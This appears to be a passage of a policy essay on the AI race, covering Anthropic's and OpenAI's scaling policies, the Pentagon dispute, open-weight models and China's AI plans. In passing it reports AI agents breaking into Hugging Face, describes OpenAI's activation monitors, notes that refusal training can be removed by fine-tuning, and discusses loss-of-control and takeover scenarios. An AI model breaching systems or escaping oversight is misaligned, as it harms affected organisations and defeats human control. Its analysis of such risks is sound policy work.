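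A footnote in the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy already allowed the company to lower its safeguards, but only if a rival had crossed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, or was about to. Anthropic would then have had to admit the overall danger and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act. The board could also change the policy at any time. The new version drops the general promise regardless of what rivals do.

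Most of Anthropic's remaining promises depend on its competitors. It still promises to delay what it calls a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the speed of AI progress, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that it has contained the risk. A single competitor can therefore release Anthropic from the first promise by being close to such a model, or from the second by failing to show that it has contained the risk. Because its American rivals are so close behind or ahead, Anthropic may rarely have to keep either promise.

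The new policy does make some things easier for outsiders to check. Anthropic must say publicly when it thinks its models pose a significant risk, even if its rivals' models are just as dangerous. If the comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the risk report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on policy changes. Since April, the trust has also been able to request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers.

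Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even when its specific commitments do not require it. Anthropic (2026) says it added language on this in April only as a clarification, because it had always been free to pause. It used this freedom in November when it delayed its next model. But an outsider cannot tell whether a company that kept going had strongly considered pausing. The old promise was easier to check because it tied a pause to a test result and a list of protections.

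### OpenAI's clause on careless competitors

OpenAI wrote an exception for competitors into its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ten months before Anthropic rewrote its own policy. The framework sets a High and a Critical level for three kinds of dangerous ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model also needs protections during development.

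If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of ability. It must meet several conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- It announces the change publicly.
- It keeps its protections stronger than the other developer's, and shares information to prove this.

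OpenAI argues that such a release would raise the danger for everyone and limit what its own caution could achieve. If one freely available model will help people make a biological weapon, ChatGPT's refusal to help protects fewer people.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when the framework came out. Its conditions make it stricter than the short version OpenAI's critics quoted, and the requirement to stay safer than the careless rival prevents an unlimited race to the bottom. But the least careful company still determines how far the others can lower their safeguards. If a rival's safeguards are much weaker than OpenAI's, OpenAI can weaken its own a great deal and still be the safer of the two.

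Another weakness of the condition about overall risk is that small increases from several companies can add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careless company's model creates a 10 per cent chance of a disaster, and that five companies that are more careful would each add one percentage point by relaxing their safeguards. Each could truthfully say that its contribution was small compared with the existing danger, but if all five relaxed their safeguards, the total would rise to about 15 per cent.

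The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate protections. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company slowed down and paused many tasks but continued the Astra training and tests that met its new security rules. The framework gave OpenAI some leeway to continue because the company had not yet confirmed that the model was Critical. OpenAI confirmed this on September 1 in *Path to Astra*, which also described the stronger safeguards.

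OpenAI also added protections that summer. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every step in training and tests that involve tools, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, after which they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The company adopted it despite the extra computing and strong competition, but only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

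Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a new framework was coming. On September 1, OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 version, which appears to remain in force, including its clause on competitors. Meanwhile, OpenAI's practice has become stricter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of development or release. OpenAI also prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

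The changes at both companies support the case against companies. Anthropic gave competition as its main reason, and OpenAI wrote its exception for careless competitors. But neither policy distinguishes between American and foreign competitors. A careless release by a lab in Hangzhou could trigger OpenAI's exception as easily as one in California, so a foreign company's conduct can weaken an American company's safeguards.

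### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic also limits what customers may do with Claude, through usage rules separate from its scaling policy. Those limits led to a dispute with the Department of Defense, which had awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic was willing to do military work, and the armed forces were already using Claude on classified networks. But the company ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

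In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts within 180 days. He also wrote that the military must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, in which AI systems don't always do what their developers intend.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to remove the two limits. Anthropic's new scaling policy took effect the same day as the meeting, but it does not cover either of the disputed uses. Officials threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a measure normally aimed at companies tied to foreign adversaries. They also threatened to force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry.

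Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He said current AI systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and AI could assemble scattered data about Americans into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also argued that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

On February 27, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department that night. It accepted the lawful-use terms but said its contract still excluded domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

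Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the label and Trump's order. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law. By September, TechRadar was writing that the attempt to label the company had failed.

The Pentagon had said it did not want to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. If that was true, removing the limits would not have sped up anything it planned to do, so Hegseth's argument about speed was a weak justification for the demand. The real disagreement was about who should set the limits. The department had a reasonable argument that a private supplier should not be able to veto lawful decisions by an elected government, especially during a war. Anthropic could reply that the law had not kept up with what AI makes possible, so "lawful"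 might include uses that no legislature had considered.

The dispute supports the case against states, but it involves the United States and is not evidence of how China treats its own developers. It shows that a government can put speed ahead of safety without any commercial motive, and that a company can resist. OpenAI's agreement shows the limits of that resistance, because a government that fails to persuade one supplier can turn to another.

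### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Governments can also make companies more careful. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, reportedly on the orders of the Commerce Department. In February, the same administration had pressed the company to loosen its limits.

The reported order is weaker evidence than the Pentagon dispute, in which both sides stated their positions publicly. The Commerce Department administers American export controls, so it may have been as concerned about who could get the model as about how the model behaved. A government can restrict a system to protect a national advantage without making it safer for the people who still have access.

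Still, such an order would support Trump's claim that the government already has considerable power over AI companies. It would also be evidence against the general claim that states weaken safeguards. Officials pushed for fewer limits when they wanted to use the technology themselves, but they may well push for more when they fear others will use it.

### Protections that users can remove

When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can check requests and answers, ban a user, or quickly replace the model. It loses this control when it publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Filters that run separately from the model offer no protection if the user does not install them.

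The remaining safeguard is the model's own tendency to refuse dangerous requests, which it learned in training. The user also has the parameters that store this tendency, and can weaken or remove it with a modest amount of further training while leaving most of the model's knowledge intact. This costs far less than training a model from scratch, because the developer has already paid for the original training. A low rate of dangerous answers at release is therefore limited reassurance about an open-weight model, whether American or Chinese.

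Nobody can reverse the release afterwards. The developer can publish a safer version and ask websites to take down the old one, but it cannot change or delete copies on other people's computers. It could still change a model that ran only on its own servers. This difference matters because a model's abilities may become clear only later. In its framework, OpenAI treats any single test of a model as a lower limit on what the model can do, since users keep finding better techniques.

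Stealing a closed model's parameters has a similar effect to releasing them openly, except that fewer people get a copy. The thief can run the model without the company's filters and train away its refusals. That is why Anthropic's old policy tied a pause in training to protection against theft.

Both American and Chinese companies publish open-weight models. Meta published its Llama series, and OpenAI published two models called gpt-oss in August 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba have published many of theirs. Open models benefit researchers, who can study them without a company's permission, and countries without a frontier developer, which can run them on their own computers.

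A company can also estimate the danger before it publishes a model's parameters. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that has been trained further, since attackers could do the same. Before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that they stayed below its High capability level. Such a test is useful only if the company is willing to cancel the release when the result is bad.

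A government can rarely identify in advance every user who will remove a model's safeguards and cause harm. It is much easier to influence the publisher's decision to release the model, or a government's decision whether to forbid the release. Publishers in both the United States and China release such models, so the problem does not show that either American companies or China is the greater danger. A ban on open-weight models in one country would protect people only from abilities that the other country's models lacked, which limits what either government can achieve alone.

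## The argument that a foreign rival is the greater danger

Those who fear China more than the companies see the same weakness in restraint at home as in a national ban on open-weight models. They expect the dangerous systems to arrive anyway, and to arrive in worse hands if American developers hold back. At its strongest, the argument has five premises:

1. Advanced AI may give the country that gets it first a decisive strategic advantage.
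2. An authoritarian state would use that advantage to repress its own people and coerce others.
3. The rival would carry on if domestic companies stopped.
4. Restraint at home therefore costs some or all of the lead.
5. A secure lead buys time to make AI safe.

Because of the point about time, even people who worry mainly about loss of control can support staying ahead.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. Dictators could use it to conquer the world and control their own populations completely. Every month of lead would matter for safety too, he argued, because rivals in a tight race would throw caution aside. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025),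 in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose this view but note that the essay has reportedly influenced American policy circles. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the best humans at every cognitive task.)

The Trump administration puts the case more bluntly. Its 2025 AI Action Plan, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away (The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*).

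The most detailed version of this argument comes from an AI company. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two futures. In one, the US government has tightened controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and curbed distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. American models in 2028 are then 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other future, the government has done neither. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing gains ground by putting them to use faster and selling them cheaply abroad.

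Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends. Tighter controls would weaken its Chinese competitors, and it also asks the government to promote exports of American AI, which it sells. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the AI race in September and preparing to go public. The argument may still be right, but each of its premises needs to be checked.

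### Whether a lead would be decisive

A country seeking to dominate every rival would have to overcome states with nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) sets out two conditions under which superintelligence could make this possible. The country's military power would have to grow suddenly, because rivals could match gradual growth or interfere in time. The country would also have to be able to prevent an enemy from retaliating with nuclear weapons.

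A superintelligence might undermine an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile launchers, or by designing a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures. He and other sceptics also point out that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. A perfect design for a missile defence would take years to build, and a rival could use that time to add decoys.

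Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine. They compare humans speculating about a superintelligence's weapons to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Neither side can test its view before such a system exists, so the premise can only be that AI *may* give a decisive advantage.

A lead in AI also gives a country little advantage if its rival can copy the models. If the rival could steal each new model within a month, a country that trained its models a year earlier would still be only a month ahead. The Straits Times reports that US security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the units of data that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. Copying a model's answers gives a company some of the model's abilities, while stealing the trained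 parameters would give it the whole model. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, leaked key information to the Soviet Union. They add that very strict security might put off talented staff and would probably concentrate the work in a few places that an enemy could attack more easily.

Anthropic has a more modest version of the premise that doesn't depend on a single decisive moment. It dislikes the word "race", because a race has a finish line, and expects a continuing contest for advantage. In this version, AI speeds up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI produces a lead in other fields. Anthropic's example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese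 government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

A limited advantage for a rival is more plausible than world conquest, but it justifies taking less risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that losing is much less frightening if the winner can't dominate everyone else, because the losers may catch up. A temporary disadvantage in hacking is a good reason to spend heavily on defence, but a poor reason to accept a substantial risk of human extinction.

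The danger also depends on what a country leads in. Bauschard (2026) writes in *The Race to What?* that the United States might have the best model for mathematics while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He thinks a lead is dangerous only when it creates a specific gap, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks that the other side can't detect or recover from. A lead of a few months on general tests of ability doesn't establish that such a gap exists.

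### What a government would do with a lead

Dictators have always needed people to watch, censor and arrest others, and those people can refuse. Anthropic's main point about China is that AI could remove this limit. It cites Xinjiang, where the security services already combine facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications, and says China exports such technology to other autocrats.

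That is strong evidence about repression at home, but weaker evidence about coercion abroad. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that "authoritarian" describes how a country governs itself, not whether it threatens others, and notes that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from AI-enabled repression. The objection is somewhat weaker if AI does give a decisive advantage, because other powers have so far been able to deter China, and its conduct abroad under those conditions is limited evidence of how it would act if they couldn't.

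The same is true of the United States. Katzke and Futerman quote an earlier essay in which Amodei hoped that democracies would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left America without an equal. A Chinese official could read this as a plan for permanent American domination.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that winning the AI race is in America's own interest. This holds if a foreign state with a decisive advantage would threaten American security, whatever its form of government. The second is that an American victory would be better for the world. Someone in Brazil has no reason to accept the second claim without evidence that the United States would use its power better than China would.

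Americans could also use powerful AI to seize control of their own country. A system that can defeat foreign armies can also defeat any domestic opponent, so Katzke and Futerman argue that a coup would be much easier for the few people who control it. These people might be company leaders, the head of a government project or members of the national security establishment. Tom Davidson and his colleagues had the same worry about the leaders of AI projects. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), Altman considers the concentration of power in one person or company one of the two major risks of AI, along with loss of control.

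A defender can answer that America has elections, independent courts and a free press, while China's ruling party has already concentrated power in its own hands. This difference gives people who value those institutions a reason to prefer an American lead. But the institutions also depend on officials and soldiers who can refuse an illegal order. Katzke and Futerman want a superintelligence to obey moral or constitutional principles that take priority over its operators' instructions. Working out those principles and checking that the system follows them would take time and public scrutiny, and a secret race reduces both.

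### Whether the rival would carry on

The claim that "China would carry on" can mean that Chinese companies would keep up their present speed, or only that they wouldn't stop altogether. If ChinaTalk is right that Chinese laboratories depend on following American ones, the claim may be true only in the second sense.

*America First*, a newsletter post, suggests that coordination among American laboratories might be enough to slow frontier AI development while keeping the American lead. It acknowledges that this is speculation and proposes testing it by measuring how much each foreign release depends on what American models have already shown in public, though nobody appears to have a good measure of this yet.

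Anthropic's paper gives this idea some support but draws a different conclusion. It says Chinese laboratories stay close to American ones by using smuggled chips, foreign data centers and distillation. A company that relies on distillation can catch up with a leader that stops, but it can't overtake that leader by distillation alone. It would also need its own research and enough chips to carry it out, and Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have the talent but not the chips. If so, an American pause would shrink the American lead faster than it would create a Chinese one.

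The rival's actions may also depend on what it expects Washington to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might make sense against an opponent that was certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible and argue that racing by one country makes its opponents more likely to race. The case for racing depends heavily on whether China is already racing, which has to be judged from evidence about its plans, spending and chips.

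### What restraint would cost

Some restraint costs very little. Scott Alexander, who favors AI safety rules, estimates their cost in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He puts the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, at about $5 million and $15 million. A company might spend $25 million on similar work. Training a next-generation model might cost $25 billion or more, so testing would add about 0.1% to the cost.

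People at AI companies told Alexander that complexity, staffing and delay would raise the figure to about 1 per cent. He adds another 1 per cent for the next round of rules, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. By his count, the United States has ten times as much computing power as China. If training costs 2 per cent more, an American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could train one about 9.8 times as large.

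Alexander also equates a tenfold advantage in computing with a lead of one to two years. If lead time grows with the logarithm of the advantage, so that each further tenfold increase adds the same amount of time, a cost of 2 per cent shortens the lead by only three to six days. It would be hard to argue that such a small loss could give China global dominance.

But Alexander's estimate covers disclosure, testing and audits, and it predates the 2026 calls for companies to slow down. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days after each much stronger model would cause a much longer delay. With two such models a year, the waits would add up to four to six months if no other work could continue during them. That is most of the six or seven months by which Chinese laboratories trail American ones, according to ChinaTalk. Alexander acknowledges that much stronger rules could slow America substantially,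 and that the Chinese threat would then be a relevant objection if China had also solved its chip shortage.

The lead also depends on policies that have little to do with safety. Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that without smuggling the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026. Smuggling would reduce that ratio to about ten, and allowing sales of advanced chips would reduce it to about two.

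NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Trump has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips, though Beijing has avoided them to develop its own. An official who allows such sales can't consistently reject a 2 per cent safety cost to protect the US lead over China. Some safety rules even protect that lead. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to report how they guard the parameters of unreleased models against theft.

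### Whether a leader would spend its lead on safety

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to be far enough ahead to "cash in" part of its lead and spend the time on alignment (quoted in Rendall et al.). A country that was 18 months ahead could spend a year on alignment and still be ahead. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a strong position.

In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a well-informed leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, which gives the idea some support. But enmity matters as much as the lead. A lead of 0.5 allows complete safety if enmity is 0.5, but only half that if enmity is 1. A policy that doubled both the lead and enmity would leave the leader no safer.

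A leader with time to spare may also choose not to use it for safety. Rendall and colleagues criticize Aschenbrenner for assuming that Washington would make a safety regime an important goal. In their view, the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about alignment. Anthropic's 2028 paper asks the government to tighten chip controls, deter distillation and promote American exports. None of these policies would require an American company to use any of its lead for safety. The paper argues that a close race puts companies under pressure to skip tests and makes governments reluctant to regulate, but easing that pressure doesn't ensure that companies will run the tests or that governments will regulate.

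A company that uses the American lead over China to pause for safety work can lose its own lead over other American companies. Suppose that one American company is two months ahead of another and eight months ahead of its nearest Chinese competitor. If it stops for six months to work on safety, it stays two months ahead of the Chinese company but falls four months behind the American one. To avoid this, the American companies would have to slow down together, under a law or an agreement that their government permits.

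Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also set out a safety argument for keeping up the pace before they criticize racing. Researchers may need powerful models to learn how to control them, and such models can do some of the research themselves. Slower progress in AI would then slow progress in alignment.

Amodei once found this argument persuasive. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too simple to teach researchers much about alignment, and he compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes that current models offer an almost endless supply of insights. On this view, the best time for a leader to use its lead to pause is when models are powerful enough to learn from but not yet powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows in advance when that will be, so a leader that waits for the ideal moment may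 miss it.

### The reply that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. They argue that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, even for the country most likely to win.

If an American superintelligence would leave China defenseless, China has a strong reason to prevent the United States from finishing it. China could steal the research and keep pace, and the United States would then gain no lasting lead. If the security is too good for that, China might attack the data centers or chip factories before the system is ready, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons.

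The paper considers three reasons China might not attack. China might not understand what is at stake, but then the United States has no rival to race against. The United States might keep its project secret, but this is unlikely given the energy, equipment and people it would need. Or China might expect to win and see no need to attack, but then the race is close and the leader has no spare time for safety.

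A deliberate attack is less certain than this reasoning suggests. Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, note that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, that an attack might not destroy the program, and that both countries have nuclear weapons.

The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and China might do the same if it saw American AI systems rapidly improving themselves. War could also begin by mistake. Automated weapons leave leaders less time to think, and a hidden cyberattack could weaken one side without its knowledge, so that both sides expect to win.

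The same assumptions make loss of control more dangerous. If a system able to defeat every army escaped human control, it would threaten the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman think such an escape would also be more likely, because one country could gain so large an advantage only if AI improved extremely fast. Control methods that had worked on weaker systems might then fail, with little time to replace them.

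Rendall and colleagues describe a "triple risk" of defeat, war and loss of control. They include defeat because a country that starts an AI race may lose it. Katzke and Futerman add the risk that someone seizes power at home, so a country that defeats a foreign dictatorship could become one itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also count slower dangers, such as gradually handing decisions to AI systems that no longer respond to human wishes. They argue that these dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who rejects one danger still has to address the others.

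The two sides also disagree about what kind of game the countries are playing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, while Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The papers use these numbers for how well one country does in each outcome:

| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
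|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing, whatever the other country does, but in the trust dilemma it should race only if it thinks the other probably will. Suppose that in the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 10 if the other country also holds back and 0 if it races, while racing is worth 2 if the other holds back and 1 if it races. If *p* is the chance that the other holds back, then holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so a country should hold back if *p* is more than one in nine. These numbers are illustrative, and numbers less favorable to holding back would require more trust.

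The main question is whether racing alone is better for a country than mutual restraint. People will favor racing only if they expect the winner to keep control of its system and to avoid both a war and a coup. The dispute about China therefore depends heavily on how hard superintelligence is to control.

### What defenders of racing can answer

Even in a trust dilemma, a country that expects its rival to race should race too. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that considers these two outcomes equally bad will build superintelligence.

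The United States should instead hold back if building the system also added a 6 per cent chance of war and a 6 per cent chance of a coup, bringing the total risk to 22 per cent. These figures are invented, and the sum assumes the outcomes are separate and equally bad. The United States should also hold back if an agreement cut the chance of China going ahead to 5 per cent.

Defenders can reply that an agreement works only if each side can check that the other is keeping it. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about this, because a superintelligence project would need large facilities and would look very different from civilian AI. Rendall and colleagues are less confident about the long run, because better methods may eventually let people build such a system with widely available hardware, which would be much harder to monitor. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues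 (2026) nevertheless argue that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium.

The defenders' best answer is that staying ahead doesn't require racing. A government can lengthen its lead by slowing the rival instead of speeding up its own companies. Export controls do this without relaxing safety tests at home. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish a general technological advantage from a race to superintelligence, and say that seeking the advantage need not include the race. Most of Anthropic's proposals are of this kind, and it presents them as a way to avoid a close race.

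This answer addresses the objection about careless developers better than the one about war. China may not care whether it falls behind because America speeds up or because America withholds chips. Bauschard cites a warning from FP Analytics, a research group, that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it thought American companies were close to AGI. China could also retaliate in milder ways, such as by placing new limits on rare earths, which American industry needs for missiles and drones. NDTV reports that fear of such limits restrains Washington.

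Anthropic also expects safety talks with China to go better if America is far ahead. A strong lead would give American negotiators more to offer and to threaten with. But a country far behind might fear that a mutual freeze would make its weakness permanent, and a country far ahead has less need to compromise.

### Whether Amodei's two positions fit together

Amodei's plan of September 2026 has three steps. AI companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He doesn't insist on this order.

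AI's faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face convinced him. He fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He writes that an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

In the same essay, Amodei argues that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. In passages quoted by Bauschard, he says Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Even if they avoided those risks, he says, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) reports that he told CBS News he has "a hawkish position on China".

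Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control but treating Chinese AI as obedient to its government. The criticism is only partly fair, because Amodei covers both possibilities in the passage Bauschard quotes. Amodei's description of American companies as "carefully preventing" alignment risks is harder to defend. They were not doing so when their models broke into other organizations, and he concedes that OpenAI was not the only company with this problem.

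Both fears can be justified at once, and Amodei combines them by allowing American companies to slow down only within their lead over China. But he wants a year or two, and Anthropic's own paper claims a lead of only "at least several months". If the lead is only that long, the companies would use it up before they had the time he considers necessary, and would have no lead left to guard against the Chinese dominance he fears.

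Export controls might stretch the lead to 12 to 24 months, but Anthropic describes that as a goal for 2028, and the swarm its CEO worries about could arrive in 2027. Unless the lead grows sooner or the swarm arrives later, he needs China to slow down too. His tone may make that less likely. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci argues that it is unrealistic to call China a grave danger and then expect it to negotiate. He suggests starting from what both sides stand to lose, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their talks on limiting nuclear weapons.

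Without China's agreement, American companies that had used up their lead would have to choose between continuing to build systems they didn't yet know how to control and letting China take the lead. Under Amodei's limit, they should continue. That is right only if a Chinese lead would by then be more dangerous than the systems the companies were building.

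## Whether China is racing, and how safe its laboratories are

Amodei's limit on slowing down assumes that China would take the lead if American companies gave it up. Whether it would depends on what the Chinese government and companies are trying to build and how close they are to building it. How dangerous a Chinese lead would be also depends on how carefully China's laboratories work.

### What Beijing's plans aim for

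China's most detailed AI policy is the AI+ Initiative, which its cabinet, the State Council (2025), published in August 2025. The council told ministries and provinces to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. It set targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

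*Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes China's 2030 target as integrating AI across 90 per cent of the economy. The actual target is narrower. Smart devices count towards it, and the State Council's examples of these include phones, cars and watches, so buying a new phone may help to meet it.

The initiative doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with an aging population. VandeHei notes that China's population has shrunk for four years in a row, which helps explain the government's interest in robots. But the State Council also wants new model designs and very large computing clusters, so the policy covers developing new AI as well as using existing AI.

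The government's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, devotes less than half a sentence to something like AGI, saying that China will explore development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. A commenter on the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* disagrees, arguing that the phrase has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and is better translated as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". On that reading, it means a system that can do many different jobs but need not match the best humans at every one.

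The phrase is also the usual Chinese term for AGI, so a translator can't settle the question. The context helps more. The clause comes at the end of a list of technologies that includes AI agents and robots, and it sets no date or target. Johanna Costigan, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), calls the government's signals about AGI "tellingly sparse" but also finds it telling that they exist.

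Beijing still treats AI as a priority. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, another contributor to the forum, counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan and six in the previous one. He sees striking similarities to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, since both aim to speed up AI and treat it as crucial to strategic competition. China can compete hard to lead in AI without trying to be the first to build superintelligence. Chan told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers want a technology that improves many industries, not AGI (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026). He added that the country's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for attack and defense.

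### Computing power and the state

A government racing to superintelligence would probably gather its best chips in one place, because training the largest models requires enormous numbers of chips working together. Transformer reports no concerted move by Beijing to do this.

China is building a national computing network to send work to data centers with spare capacity, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in the DigiChina forum. Local governments built many of these centers to meet official targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them. TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026) reports that Xi warned provinces in January against reckless spending. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) also says China allocates AI chips to companies inefficiently. A network that shares chips among thousands of users makes better use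 of them, but it doesn't give any one laboratory enough for a record training run.

This is good evidence that China had no secret national project on the scale Aschenbrenner feared, though it can't rule out a smaller one. It is weaker evidence about whether Chinese companies are racing, since American companies are racing even though the US government hasn't centralized computing power either.

The state could also change course. According to enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, a Greek summary of *New York Times* reporting, Xi told businesspeople and researchers in February that China should make full use of its ability to concentrate resources on major projects. The five-year plan calls for exploring very large clusters. The state also has the money. Economists estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, and the government and state banks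 promised hundreds of billions more in 2025.

It is also hard to tell how much of Beijing's present strategy is a choice and how much is forced by a shortage of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that spreading AI through the economy suits a country with strong industry and plenty of specialized data. She also thinks it would make little sense for laboratories with few advanced chips to put all their resources into ever-larger models. If the shortage is the main reason, China might begin to race once it had enough chips. This would be a reason for tight export controls even if China isn't racing now.

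### What Chinese companies are trying to build

Several Chinese companies want AGI, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now also called Z.ai), whose heads have all said so. Their spending has been modest by American standards. According to Transformer, Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, including its public share sale, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

Some leading Chinese scientists also have a different idea of how to reach AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, and Zhu Songchun, who runs an institute for general AI in Beijing, believe that a system needs a body that can act in the physical world, so they see building robots as part of the path to AGI. An American who expects AGI to come from larger language models could mistake this work for a lack of ambition.

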